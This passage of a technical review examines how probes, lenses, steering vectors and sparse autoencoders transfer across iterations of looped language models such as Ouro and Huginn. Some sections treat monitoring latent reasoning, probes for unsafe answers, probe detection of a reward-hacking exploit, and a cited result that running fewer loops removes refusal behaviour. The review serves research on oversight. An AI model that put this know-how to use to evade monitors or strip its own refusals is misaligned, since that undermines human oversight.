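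Turning these experiments into a transfer test would take little work. Once each virtual layer has a trained probe, a researcher only has to run it on stored states from the same layer at other iterations. The curves that Blayney and colleagues published correspond to the diagonal of the transfer matrix, and the other entries require no further training.

### The window of the Jacobian lens

The choice of target layer for a Jacobian lens strongly affects when a concept seems to appear. Using the lenses that they had fitted to the end of each iteration in Ouro, Wang and Reid followed three prompts:

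- For the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was already the top word at the end of iteration 1.
- For the currency of the boot-shaped country, the middle of iteration 1 gave "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy" appeared in iteration 2.
- For 47 + 38, the answer settled in the middle of the block only in iteration 4, though "eighty" was readable at the end of iteration 2.

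Wang and Reid conclude from three prompts that harder questions take more iterations. That is not much evidence, and a larger study found little effect of difficulty. Olszowiec and colleagues counted how often the most likely next token changed during the loop on mathematics problems of five difficulty levels. The average number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels in all eight models. Only Huginn on plain arithmetic showed a clear increase, from 1.3 to 1.7 changes as the numbers grew from one digit to three. Most words in a written solution are easy to predict even if the problem is hard, so a count over all tokens could hide the delays that Wang and Reid saw for particular concepts.

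Huginn shows more clearly how a lens can mislead. For the prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, four lenses read the same run of the model:

| Target of the lens | Iterations at which "Tokyo" ranked first |
|---|---|
| End of iteration 4 | 2–3 |
| End of iteration 8 | 7 |
| End of iteration 12 | 10–11 |
| Final output, after iteration 16 | 14–15 |

"Tokyo" was readable by iteration 2 or 3, but each lens works reliably only over the one or two iterations before its target. Someone with only the second lens might therefore wrongly conclude that Huginn computes the answer at iteration 7.

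The same effect produced a false trend when Wang and Reid counted how often related words appeared among a lens's top eight at each layer and token position. Their prompt was about what the largest land animal eats. With four unevenly spaced lenses, the count rose with depth, as if Huginn were gradually accumulating concepts, but later states were also closer on average to their lens's target than earlier ones. After Wang and Reid fitted twelve more lenses, which put every state within one iteration of a target, the total count rose from 638 to 1,622 and became roughly level across the middle of the loop.

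Spacing the targets evenly therefore matters as much as fitting the lens well. Huginn's maps match only at equal offsets, so a researcher who reuses one at another iteration has to move the source and the target by the same number of iterations.

The Jacobian lens also can't detect information that the model holds but isn't currently using, because it measures how the state influences a later state. When Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 20 words to keep in mind, the lens recovered only about two words from Ouro and Huginn and fewer than one from the ordinary model, Qwen. A different way of decoding the same states roughly doubled these numbers. If the lens doesn't find a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. A trained probe can detect unused information as long as that information lies along a consistent direction.

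### Choosing an iteration to monitor

A monitor for a looped model has to read the state at some iteration, and the last one is not always the best. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec and colleagues applied five measurements, which they call lenses, to eight models. The lenses measure how the state settles, when the top token becomes final, which iteration predicts best, whether attention heads change roles, and how the loop responds to noise. The researchers let the loop run to the end and used the model's own output path to read a prediction from the state after each iteration. Unlike the Jacobian lens, none of these lenses involves fitting a new map.

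The best iteration was found by measuring how accurately each one predicted the next token of the prompt, where the correct token is known. Huginn's accuracy rose from 0.454 to 0.620, with 95% of the gain reached by iteration 8 to 10. The base Ouro models did best at iteration 3 or 4. Running Ouro-1.4B for two more iterations than in training lowered its accuracy from 0.605 to 0.580.

The versions of Ouro trained for reasoning predicted prompts best at iteration 1 or 2 on most datasets, and worse after that. Their loss at the last iteration was 5% higher than at the first in the smaller model and 22% higher in the larger one. Reasoning training may have adapted the later iterations to writing solutions, so that their output directions no longer suit the prompt even though the states still hold information about the text. A new probe trained at each iteration to predict the next prompt token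 would show how much of that information remains.

Monitoring only the last iteration can also miss a correct prediction. For 3–11% of prompt tokens, an earlier iteration predicted the right token but the last one didn't. However, a majority vote over iterations never beat the best single iteration.

Training required the output layer to work at several depths in both Ouro and Huginn, so its success is weak evidence of how well a researcher's probe for harmfulness or plurality, fitted at one iteration, would transfer to others.

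In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) tested trained probes on properties a monitor might look for. They ran four Ouro models for one to eight iterations and read the state 80% of the way through the layers. One set of probes classified answers as safe or unsafe, and another classified solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. Each training set had 16,000 examples. They also asked the models to make the same judgments in words.

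With more iterations, the models' written judgments generally improved while the probes slowly got worse. The probes were more accurate than the judgments, so their decline explains part of the narrowing gap between the two. Chen and colleagues suggest that looping may erase some of the information in the state.

Their description implies that they trained new probes for each number of iterations. If so, a simple rotation can't explain the decline, but nonlinear re-encoding could, since it would hide information from a linear probe without removing it. Half of the tested depths also went beyond Ouro's usual four iterations, and past that point its states drift and its answers get worse. But Kirin's probes became more accurate over the first four iterations at layers 8, 16 and 24. Both results may be right, because Kirin's probes read earlier layers and a different property.

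### When the input explains the score

A probe can work at every iteration because the input already contains the answer. Fatima demonstrated this in *When Depth Adds Nothing* by training a looped model of 2.3 million parameters with reinforcement learning on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward, then fitting probes at every iteration to detect the resulting exploit.

The probes had an AUROC of 1.0 at all depths. But probes on the model from before reinforcement learning also scored 1.0, as did probes on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the text before the first layer. A single bit recording whether the input contained a leak scored 0.99. A monitor could therefore have read from the input anything the loop provided, and Fatima argues that all studies of this kind should include an input baseline.

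This control is especially important for transfer tests on models with input injection. In these models, as in the rotating loop described earlier, a property of the text can keep the same direction across iterations even while the features the loop computes rotate. A plurality probe might transfer perfectly only because the word "keys" enters the block in the same way each time.

Besides input embeddings, simple information about the question or the text can also produce a high probe score. Kirin trained a probe to predict, from the first 48 tokens of Ouro's reasoning, whether its eventual answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. On a second set of questions, the probe scored 0.683, but confidence combined with facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it required, scored 0.681. A separate language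 model trained to read the same text did about as well as the probe on both sets.

The probe's scores still contained some information beyond difficulty. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 test pairs. Comparing answers to the same question is a good way to remove difficulty from the score, but a reader of the visible text did equally well on these pairs.

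Chance is not always the right baseline either. Kirin's probes for ranking answers scored 0.33–0.42 when trained on shuffled labels, above the chance level of 0.28, and Kirin did not find out why. The probe at layer 8 of iteration 1 beat its own shuffled control by only 0.06. *Inside the Loop* accounts for this by subtracting a shuffled-label probe's accuracy from the real probe's. It also keeps each prompt entirely within the training set or the test set, so a probe can't benefit from having seen the same permutation before.

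### How to test a reader across iterations

The following test combines the useful parts of these studies:

1. Choose a property that the loop has to compute and that has the same label at every iteration, such as the third node of a walk.
2. Split the data by prompt. Record the states of the same tokens at one layer of the block, over several early and late iterations.
3. Train a probe at every iteration until its accuracy stops improving. Do this twice, on separate halves of the training data. The cosine between the two sets of weights shows how similar two estimates of the same direction can be expected to look.
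4. Run every probe at every iteration, moving probes both forwards and backwards. Record accuracy and AUROC, and compare each result with that of a new probe trained at the target iteration.
5. Repeat the transfers after recentring the states, and again after a Procrustes rotation. Fit both corrections on the training prompts only.
6. Train control probes on shuffled labels, on the input embeddings and on the states of an untrained copy of the network. Add a baseline that uses only visible features such as length.
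7. Report the results separately for tokens whose states are still changing, since transfer between identical states is trivial.

Different causes should leave different patterns:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The old probe loses accuracy but not AUROC, and recentring restores its accuracy | The mean shifted |
| Probes fail in both directions, new ones work, and the Procrustes rotation restores the old ones | The basis changed |
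| An early probe fails late, but a late probe works as well early as a new one | The early signal was weak |
| New linear probes fail at the later iteration, but a nonlinear probe works | The block re-encoded the property |
| All probes transfer, and a probe on the input embeddings does equally well | The property came from the text |

The test set must also be large enough. With 600 groups of test answers, Kirin could measure a change in accuracy to within about four percentage points. In the plurality example with δ/σ = 4, a feature can turn by 40 degrees before a fixed probe loses that much. To rule out smaller turns, a researcher could collect more data, or compare the directions themselves as well as the probes' scores.

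## Changing features: steering vectors and ablations

Steering is harder than probing. A probe needs the right direction only at the iteration where it reads the state, but every later iteration processes a steered state before the model answers. Even a vector with the right direction can fail if its effect fades over those iterations or if they restore what it replaced. Wang and Reid found signs of both problems when they edited concepts in Ouro and Huginn.

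### A vector added once

Suppose a loop is close to its fixed point when a researcher adds a small vector v to the state. Let J be the Jacobian of one full iteration on that prompt, not an average over many prompts as in the Jacobian lens. One iteration later, the difference between the edited and unedited states is Jv, and after n iterations it is

Jⁿ v

After eight iterations, 0.4% of v is left if J halves every vector, and 43% is left if J multiplies every vector by 0.9. The numbers in this part and the next illustrate the formulas and are not measurements of any model.

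An ablation removes the state's component along a direction. This amounts to adding a vector equal to minus that component, so the same formula applies. If J halves the added vector at every iteration, 87.5% of the removed component is back after three iterations, so a settled loop largely reverses a single early ablation.

Rotation can reverse an edit's effect. If J shrinks vectors by a factor of 0.9 and also rotates them by 90 degrees, the difference points along −v after two iterations, with 81% of its original length, so a push towards "plural" becomes a push towards "singular". A 90-degree rotation comes full circle after four iterations, and at least one trained loop has a cycle of this length. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) describes a model trained on parity (whether a count is odd or even) whose states nearly repeat every four iterations, though this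 result is about whole states, not a feature direction.

If the spectral radius is below 1, v eventually fades, but it may grow first. For example, the matrix J with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, yet it turns the vector (0, 1) into (2, 0.5), which is about twice as long and points 76 degrees away from the original. After eight iterations, the vector is still 32 times longer than if each iteration had simply halved it. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) reports Jacobians like this in small looped models trained on Sudoku, graph and addition problems. In the successful models, the largest factor by which one iteration could stretch a vector was about 4 to 5.4 times the spectral radius, although random vectors did not grow. Tests with random noise may therefore poorly predict what happens to a carefully chosen steering vector.

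### A vector added at every iteration

If the researcher adds v at every iteration, each new copy joins what is left of the earlier ones. As long as J's spectral radius is below 1, the total difference approaches

v + Jv + J²v + … = (I − J)⁻¹ v

If J halves vectors, the total is 2v. If J multiplies them by 0.9 without rotating them, the total is 10v, so a vector that is the right length to add once could be far too strong when added repeatedly. But if J also rotates vectors by 90 degrees, the copies partly cancel, and the total is about 0.74 times as long as v and lies 42 degrees away from it, however long the loop runs.

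Adding the same vector v at every iteration can produce a total edit that points in a different direction from v, even when J rotates nothing. Suppose v has equal parts along two perpendicular directions, and the loop keeps 95% of the first part per iteration but only 50% of the second. The first part builds up to 20 times its original size and the second to twice its size. The total ends up 6 degrees from the first direction, whereas v is 45 degrees from it. Most of the final effect then comes from the part of v that fades more slowly, which may not be the part the researcher cared about.

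Input injection also adds a vector at every iteration, and the same formula gives the 49-degree angle at which the feature settled in the earlier two-dimensional loop. Changing the injection is therefore another way to steer. *Looped Transformers with Source-Centered State Evolution* (2026) rescaled only the injected text in a trained model, and the state's path shifted according to how much the text was rescaled.

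Both formulas require a small push and a loop near its fixed point. In a loop that has not settled, the Jacobian differs from one iteration to the next, so a product of n different matrices replaces Jⁿ. Ouro also stops after four iterations, so little can build up.

### How quickly edits fade in trained models

Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, added random noise to the state partway through several models. The noise was a tenth as long as the state. In Huginn, it shrank to 0.892 of its length with each iteration, which would leave 40% after eight iterations. In Sona, a looped model with 543 million parameters, it grew by 6.7% with each iteration. It also grew slightly from layer to layer in two ordinary language models, so noise does not normally fade in deep networks.

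At Huginn's rate, 56% of the noise should remain after five iterations, but Wang and Reid's average map shrinks a change in the middle of Huginn's loop to less than 0.06 of its original size within four or five iterations. For a single prompt, their size measure is the typical factor by which the map scales random noise, so the two figures should be similar. They probably differ because the changes persist on each prompt but point in different directions on different prompts, so they cancel in the average. The comparison is rough because the studies used different texts, iteration counts and sizes of change. If the comparison holds, a fixed vector added early in Huginn's loop would still alter the later state, but in a direction that varies between prompts.

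Viakhirev and colleagues' result for Huginn seems to conflict with this fading. They followed 2,585 tokens and found that none settled, with an effective rate of 1.000 per iteration. In their small models, this rate describes the direction that fades most slowly. If it means the same for Huginn, a few directions could persist almost indefinitely while nearly everything else fades. That would also be compatible with Blayney and colleagues' finding that almost all tokens reach a fixed point, because their test tolerates movements of up to 18 degrees. Lasting directions could be useful for steering, but nobody has shown what they represent.

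The effect of a steering vector also depends on the length of the state. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that a state's direction can settle while its length keeps growing. In models that normalise the input to each half-layer, the layers respond only to the direction, so a vector of fixed length has less effect at later iterations. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a state of length 50 by 11 degrees, but a state of length 200 by only 3. A fair comparison of the same edit at two iterations would scale it to the length of the state.

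### Swapping a concept in Ouro

Wang and Reid tested edits on prompts whose answers depend on an intermediate concept. For example, if a question about a currency depends on Italy, replacing Italy with Japan inside the model should change the answer to the yen. At every token position in the middle layers of the block, they took the state's component along the Jacobian lens direction for the original concept and moved it to the one for the replacement. After a swap, there is little left to move until the network rebuilds the original component, so repeated swaps don't build up the way repeated additions of a vector do.

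The table shows how often the answer changed to the one implied by the replacement. Each category had 48 trials. In a fourth category, numbers, the answer never changed.

| Iterations edited in Ouro-2.6B | All 192 trials | Countries | Months | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 21% | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 only | 29% | – | – | – |
| 4 only | 25% | 30 | 12 | 6 |
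| 2, 3 and 4, at double strength | 7% | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The same swap worked in 42% of trials on Qwen, the ordinary model, so looping does not explain most of the failures. Success fell from 38% to between 21% and 29% when the edit covered only one iteration, and this drop does seem specific to the loop. The differences among the three single-iteration edits are within the margin of error.

To find out why the single edits failed, Wang and Reid tracked how highly Ouro ranked the original and replacement answers after each iteration. Without an edit, the original answer usually ranked first by the end of iteration 2.

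When Wang and Reid edited only iteration 2, the swap took effect at first. In the failed trials, the replacement answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that iteration. By iteration 4 it had dropped to 44, and the original answer ranked first again. They conclude that the later iterations recomputed the original answer from the rest of the context.

Edits to iteration 4 alone failed differently, since no later iteration could undo them. The original answer already ranked first when iteration 4 began, and the swap raised the replacement only to a median rank of 11. A late edit has to make the whole change from one answer to the other by itself, whereas an early edit can also change what later iterations compute. When edits to all three iterations succeeded, the original answer fell to a median rank of 294.

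Wang and Reid's rule that an edit must continue through every remaining iteration seems too strong, given the results for separate categories. For countries, editing iteration 2 alone worked almost as often as editing all three iterations. The longer edit's advantage comes entirely from months and animals. The separation between directions can't fully explain this difference. Wang and Reid point out that the directions for different countries are well separated, with an average cosine of 0.36, while those for months are closer together, at 0.67. But the animal directions are almost as well separated as the country ones, at 0.39, and single edits still did badly on them.

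Editing three iterations also means making three times as many edits, so a stronger edit at iteration 2 alone might work as well. But Wang and Reid report results at double strength only for edits to all three iterations, where doubling cut the success rate to 7%. This suggests that the normal edits were already close to the strength at which they disrupt the network, so strengthening a failing edit is unlikely to make it work.

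The experiment doesn't show whether one steering direction works throughout Ouro's loop, because it took the directions for each iteration from that iteration's own lens. Repeating it with the directions from iteration 2 in all three iterations would test this. Ouro's maps are similar at matched offsets, which gives some reason to expect that a single direction would work, at least for concepts tied to single words.

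### The last window in Huginn

In Huginn, Wang and Reid made the same swaps in the last three lens windows of a 16-iteration run, and 13% of the answers changed. Editing only the last window also changed 13%, with identical counts in every category, while editing only the second-to-last window changed 3%. Doubling the strength in all three windows reduced the share of changed answers from 13% to 1%.

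The overall rate is low partly because Huginn answered only 44% of the questions correctly before any edit, compared with 66% for Ouro. The comparison between windows is more informative, since the model and the questions are the same.

Wang and Reid say the edit in the second-to-last window failed because a lens's directions are valid only near its own target. But they made that edit near its own lens's target, so the directions were probably suitable at the time. About four more iterations then ran, roughly twice as long as old content lasted in Huginn in the injection experiments. The edit therefore more likely worked briefly and then disappeared. Checking the replacement's rank at the end of the second-to-last window would settle the question.

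If edits to Huginn's state disappear because the injected text restores the original content, editing the injected text may work better. Replacing it with another prompt's encoding worked every time in the earlier tests, but Wang and Reid did not try adding a single concept direction to the injected text, which would be closer to ordinary steering.

### Removing one direction or ten

Wang and Reid also removed concepts without replacing them. For a direction d of length 1, they changed the state h to

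h − (h · d) d

and counted how many previously correct answers stayed correct. In the simpler version, d was the lens direction of the concept that the question was about. In the wider version, they found the ten word directions that together best rebuilt each state and removed all ten.

| Where they removed the directions | Answers kept, one direction | Answers kept, ten directions |
|---|---|---|
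| Ouro, iteration 2 only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Ouro, iteration 4 only | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Ouro, iterations 2 to 4 | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Huginn, last window only | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Huginn, last three windows | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |

Removing ten directions at Ouro's second iteration shows that the iteration matters a great deal for the answer, whereas removing only one would suggest that it doesn't matter. After losing one direction, Ouro can apparently recompute the concept from related information elsewhere in the state. Removing ten probably takes away much of that information too.

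Huginn kept 27 of 28 answers even after removing ten directions in the second-to-last window. Input injection would explain the contrast with Ouro, since it lets Huginn rebuild the concept from the text, while Ouro has only what is left in its state. The effect of the wider removal on Ouro lasted through two more iterations, which also counts against the idea that Ouro's loop simply shrinks every edit.

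However, the wider version needs a better control. For comparison, Wang and Reid removed ten directions belonging to random words from iterations 2 to 4, and Ouro kept 37 of 42 answers. But ten random directions account for much less of a state than the ten that best rebuild it. In Ouro, 50 directions chosen to best rebuild the state explain about a fifth of its variation. A fairer control would remove equally large components unrelated to the question.

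The result for a single direction could also arise because iteration 2 represents the concept along several directions at once. Removing one would then leave the others in place, with nothing for the later iterations to rebuild. Measuring the component along d again at iteration 3, after the ablation, would help show which explanation is right.

Wang and Reid repeated these tests on the version of Ouro-2.6B trained further in reasoning. The model kept 97% of its answers when they removed one direction at iteration 2, but only 4 of 38 when they removed ten. Swaps across all three iterations succeeded in 35% of trials, compared with 17% for swaps at iteration 2 alone. Reasoning training evidently did not change the pattern much.

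### Rerouting an answer and reporting a new concept

Replacing a concept that a model is already using had a very different effect from adding an unrelated one. In the first test, Wang and Reid replaced a concept that the model was about to output with another. The replacement appeared among Huginn's five most likely words in 124 of 126 trials, and among Ouro's in 106 of 133.

The second test added a concept that the model was not computing and checked whether the model would report it. The added concept became Ouro's top prediction in 31% of trials. In Huginn, none of the 97 concepts reached the top 100, although the strongest additions improved the median rank from 40,666 to 16,258. Qwen did not report any of the added concepts.

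Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's success to deep supervision, which neither of the other two models had. This is plausible, but the two tests also changed the states at different token positions. The swap covered every position, including the one that produces the answer, while the addition covered only the tokens of the user's instruction, so attention had to carry the concept to the answer. Huginn may have lost the concept before that happened. Adding it at the final position as well would help separate the two explanations.

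Huginn's near-perfect score in the first test is also a poor measure of how well one can steer its reasoning. A lens direction raises its word's score at the lens's target, so adding it shortly before the output is close to editing the output itself. The 13% success rate on questions where the model has to use the new concept is a better measure.

### Three reasons for a failed edit

An edit may fail because its direction is wrong for that iteration, because its effect decays, or because the loop reconstructs the original content. Any of these can leave the final answer unchanged, so telling them apart requires examining the states between the edit and the answer. The basic measurement is the difference between the states of an edited and an unedited run, at the same layer in each later iteration. In Huginn, both runs should start from the same random initial state.

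A wrong direction should be visible immediately. If a vector from iteration 1 fails at iteration 4, researchers can build a new vector of the same length at iteration 4, using the same labelled examples, and compare the two. If only the new vector changes the answer, the old direction was wrong at iteration 4, and if both fail, the failure has another cause.

Few studies have compared such contrastive directions, made by subtracting one group's average state from another's, between the iterations of a loop. The main evidence comes from *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, which compares Ouro's early and late directions. At the lowest similarity it reports, 0.412, a vector would have to be 2.4 times longer to deliver the intended push, and it would also add a sideways push more than twice as large as the intended one. Ouro and Huginn responded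 badly to doubled edits, so building a new vector seems much safer than lengthening the old one.

Steering directions also change with depth in ordinary models, so a change between two places in a loop may not result from looping. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) finds that most of its steering directions turn substantially between layers, while one built from descriptions of personas keeps a cosine of about 0.4–0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. This is another reason to compare the same layer in different iterations. Diffusion models, which generate images by running one network over many denoising steps, are an encouraging analogy. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), Meral, Oktay and colleagues fitted separate steering vectors for early and late steps, but one shared set worked nearly as well.

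With decay, the edit works at first, but the difference between the runs then shrinks, whatever the vector represents. A useful control is to add other vectors of the same length, including directions for unrelated concepts, and check whether the differences they cause shrink at the same rate. Random noise alone is not enough, because it can fade while particular directions grow.

In reconstruction, the network computes the original concept again, so an edit that replaces it may fade much faster than an unrelated vector of the same length. Near a fixed point, decay and reconstruction are hard to tell apart, because a state that returns to its fixed point also recovers its original content. A researcher can separate them by removing the information the loop would need to rebuild the concept. In the currency question, this could mean replacing "boot" in the injected text with an uninformative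 word when making the edit. If the edit then lasts, the loop was rebuilding Italy from that clue. If it fades just as quickly, decay is the better explanation.

Copying whole states is a further check that does not require finding the right vector. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) replaces a state in one run with the state from another example or another iteration, once or repeatedly over later iterations. If copying a state from the "Japan" version of a question changes the answer but a steering vector does not, the vector was inadequate. If a single copy fails and a repeated one works, the later iterations are undoing the edit. The copy should cover only some token positions, because in a loop without input injection, copying all of them would turn one run into the other.

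An edit may not stay reliable throughout a loop even if it is adjusted to the current state. The trained map that Wu and colleagues placed before a frozen block makes a simple adjustment of this kind, and it still lost accuracy with reuse.

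## Sparse autoencoders trained at one iteration

A probe or steering vector relies on one direction, but a sparse autoencoder relies on thousands. Many designs also give each feature a threshold below which it stays off. Nobody seems to have published a test of an autoencoder trained at one iteration of a looped language model and run at another. The best available evidence therefore comes from arithmetic and from results on related tools and networks.

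### How an autoencoder fails on another iteration's states

A more general form of the encoder and decoder described earlier is

f = φ(W_e (h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

where φ takes the place of ReLU and keeps the feature activations f sparse, and ĥ is again the rebuilt state. In the JumpReLU design, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses, φ sets a feature to zero if its input is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves the input unchanged. Each feature has a detection direction in W_e, which determines when it fires, and a representation direction in W_d, which the decoder adds to the rebuilt state. These names come from *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). Both directions are fixed once training ends.

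For example, a plurality feature might have a detection direction of length 1, a threshold of 0.8 and no bias. At the iteration the autoencoder was trained on, the feature's input is 2.0 for a plural subject and 0.2 for a singular one. The table shows how the same feature responds if the states change in one way at a later iteration.

| Change in the states | Input, plural | Input, singular | Result |
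|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.2 | Fires on plural subjects only |
| Mean shifts by +1.0 along the detection direction | 3.0 | 1.2 | Fires on both |
| Mean shifts by −1.5 along it | 0.5 | −1.3 | Never fires |
| Distances from the mean grow fivefold | 10.0 | 1.0 | Fires on both |
| Plurality turns by 60° | 1.0 | 0.2 | Fires weakly on plural subjects |
| Plurality turns by 70° | 0.68 | 0.2 | Never fires |

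After a turn of θ, the input for the plural subject is 2.0 cos θ, which drops below the threshold at 66 degrees. An input that started at 1.0 would drop below it at 37 degrees, so a feature's weak activations disappear first as the angle grows.

A rotated feature can also activate a dictionary feature with the wrong label. At 60 degrees, the rotated feature has a component of length 1.73 perpendicular to the old detection direction. If another dictionary feature detects that component, it will fire more strongly than the plurality feature. The reconstruction is also wrong, because the decoder still writes plurality along the old direction. If the detection and representation directions are the same, the decoder recovers a quarter of the feature's squared length at 60 degrees and nothing at 70.

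Another popular design, TopK, has no fixed threshold and keeps only the k largest inputs, so a change in length has little effect on which features fire. But the autoencoder still activates k features when it reads states it represents badly, so counting active features does not detect the problem.

As with probes, researchers can correct for shifts and growth without labels. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a transformer that plays Othello, the autoencoders subtract a stored mean from each state and multiply the result by a stored scale. Both values may be wrong at another iteration, but researchers can recompute them from a sample of its states. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which studies a model of patients' disease histories, normalises each state separately. This corrects for growth but not for a shift in the mean.

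Neither correction helps with features that were absent from the training states. The decoder has no direction for them, so their content either stays in the error, h − ĥ, or spreads over features that represent something else. Features tied to words may rarely be absent. Ouro needs two iterations to work out Italy from "the country shaped like a boot", but a large training set at iteration 1 would include many mentions of Italy by name. Features that only later iterations compute, such as the result of a second reasoning step, are more likely to be missing.

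### Autoencoders on looped puzzle networks

Wang and Reid describe earlier interpretability work on Ouro and Huginn as either decoding states through the output layer or studying how the states move. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) did train autoencoders on a smaller looped network in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. The network, HRM, has 27 million parameters and reuses its weights for up to 16 steps to solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes.

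They report the steps at which several features peak, ranging from 0 to 14, so they evidently ran one dictionary across steps. However, no feature matched a single property well: the best match had a correlation of 0.41 with whether a digit repeated another in its 3 × 3 box, and 0.40 with a different property. The peak steps are therefore weak evidence of when a particular concept appears.

Rodrigues and Kang also removed features to see which ones mattered. On Sudoku, removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of correct cells by 3.63 percentage points, compared with 3.42 for 50 random ones. They conclude that HRM spreads its computation widely across the state.

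The autoencoder may have caused much of this damage. About 88% of its 2,048 features never fired or fired less than 0.1% of the time. If the random features came from the whole dictionary, about 44 of every 50 would hardly ever be active, and removing them should do almost nothing. Removing 32 features also did far more damage (about 12 points) than removing 50 or 64. A plausible explanation is that the intervention replaced HRM's state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which would hurt accuracy whichever features were removed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* avoids this problem by adding the reconstruction error h − ĥ back, so that inserting the autoencoder changes nothing by itself. Any test across iterations needs the same precaution, because the error will probably be larger at an iteration the autoencoder wasn't trained on.

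Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, trained autoencoders at a single chosen step of HRM and of a similar network, TRM, to measure whether a feature's effect stays within one part of a puzzle, such as a corridor of a maze. Running the same autoencoders at the other steps would directly test whether their features transfer between steps, though in puzzle networks rather than language models.

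### A dictionary made from lens directions

For looped language models, the nearest thing to a sparse autoencoder is Wang and Reid's concept inventory. It describes each state as a short weighted list of words, using the Jacobian lens direction for each word in the vocabulary, scaled to length 1. The list comes from a greedy search:

1. Start with the whole state as the remainder.
2. Choose the word whose direction has the largest positive dot product with the remainder.
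3. Refit the weights of all the words chosen so far, without allowing negative weights, and subtract their sum from the state to get a new remainder.
4. Repeat until the list has 50 words or no positive dot product is left.

A word counts as present if it is among the first 25 choices and its weight is at least 5% of the state's length. For their prompt about what the largest land animal eats, Wang and Reid counted words that the model used in its reply or that were related to it. In all four iterations of Ouro, the middle layers held more of these words per layer than the other layers did (22.3 against 16.6 in the last iteration), which produces four bands of activity. In Huginn, the count rose over the first few iterations, then stayed between 31 and 44 per iteration for eleven iterations, and jumped to 92 in the coda.

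The inventory can also track a concept across iterations. When Ouro was asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, it gave the correct answer, the lira. The count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the iterations, while the count for "euro" fell from 259 in iteration 2 to 188. Huginn gave the wrong answer, the euro, and words for Italy or its currency appeared only five times across all its virtual layers.

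A trained autoencoder learns its directions from the states, whereas the inventory takes them from the output layer's word vectors and the lens. The inventory can list only concepts that have a one-token name, which excludes concepts like "the subject of this sentence is plural". It also covers only part of the state: in Huginn, 50 words explain about 10% of the variance, half as much as in Ouro. Finally, it runs a new search on every state instead of using an encoder with fixed weights.

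The inventory uses a separate set of directions at every virtual layer, which is the most important difference for the question of drift. "Italy" at iteration 2 and "Italy" at iteration 4 may therefore have different directions despite sharing a name. The four bands and the plateau show that related words can be found throughout the loop using suitable directions, but this would be true whether or not those directions change between iterations.

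To turn the inventory into a transfer test, one could search Ouro's states at iteration 4 using the directions from the same layer at iteration 3, then check whether the same words appear with similar weights. This requires no training. Ouro's lens maps are similar at matched offsets, which gives some reason to expect that the words and weights would match.

### Two dictionaries can disagree without drift

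Differences between the features of an autoencoder trained at iteration 5 and one trained at iteration 20 don't necessarily show drift, because two autoencoders trained on the same states also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They then matched the features one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners, once using detection directions and once using representation directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

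Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Many of the unshared features still had clear interpretations, so they are not all noise. Overlap was higher with smaller dictionaries and longer training, and higher with the older ReLU design than with TopK.

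Suppose dictionaries trained at iterations 5 and 20 of Huginn share 30% of their features. Two dictionaries trained at iteration 5 with different seeds might also share 30%, in which case the overlap is no evidence of drift. The comparison needs several seeds at each iteration, and only a lower overlap between iterations than within them would suggest that something has changed.

The 0.7 cutoff also misses moderate turns. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, so a feature could turn by 30 degrees and still count as shared. Comparing the distributions of cosines would be more sensitive than comparing the shared fractions.

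Using the same seed at every iteration makes the dictionaries agree more, but two features that start in the same position may stay close just because training did not move them far. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matched autoencoder features between layers of Gemma 2, an ordinary language model. Paulo and Belrose later learned that all the autoencoders in the collection it used had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

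Higher-level descriptions, such as how many features fall in each broad class, may be more stable than individual features. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained autoencoders on models that recur over tokens rather than depth. Fewer than 1% of the learned features matched between seeds at a cosine above 0.9, but the numbers of features in two broad classes varied by only 4–12%. Similar counts at two iterations of a loop would therefore be weak evidence that the features are the same.

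Running a single autoencoder at both iterations avoids most of these problems because there is only one set of features. The seed then matters only for judging how good the result is.

### Four ways to cover the whole loop

If a dictionary trained at one iteration doesn't transfer to the others, there are several alternatives, which the table compares for one layer of Ouro-1.4B over its four iterations, with 16 features for each of the state's 2,048 coordinates. An autoencoder of this size has about 134 million weights, nearly a tenth as many as the model.

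| Design | Weights | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| A separate dictionary for each iteration | 537 million | Which features at different iterations are the same |
| One dictionary trained on pooled iterations | 134 million | Whether two features are one property that turned |
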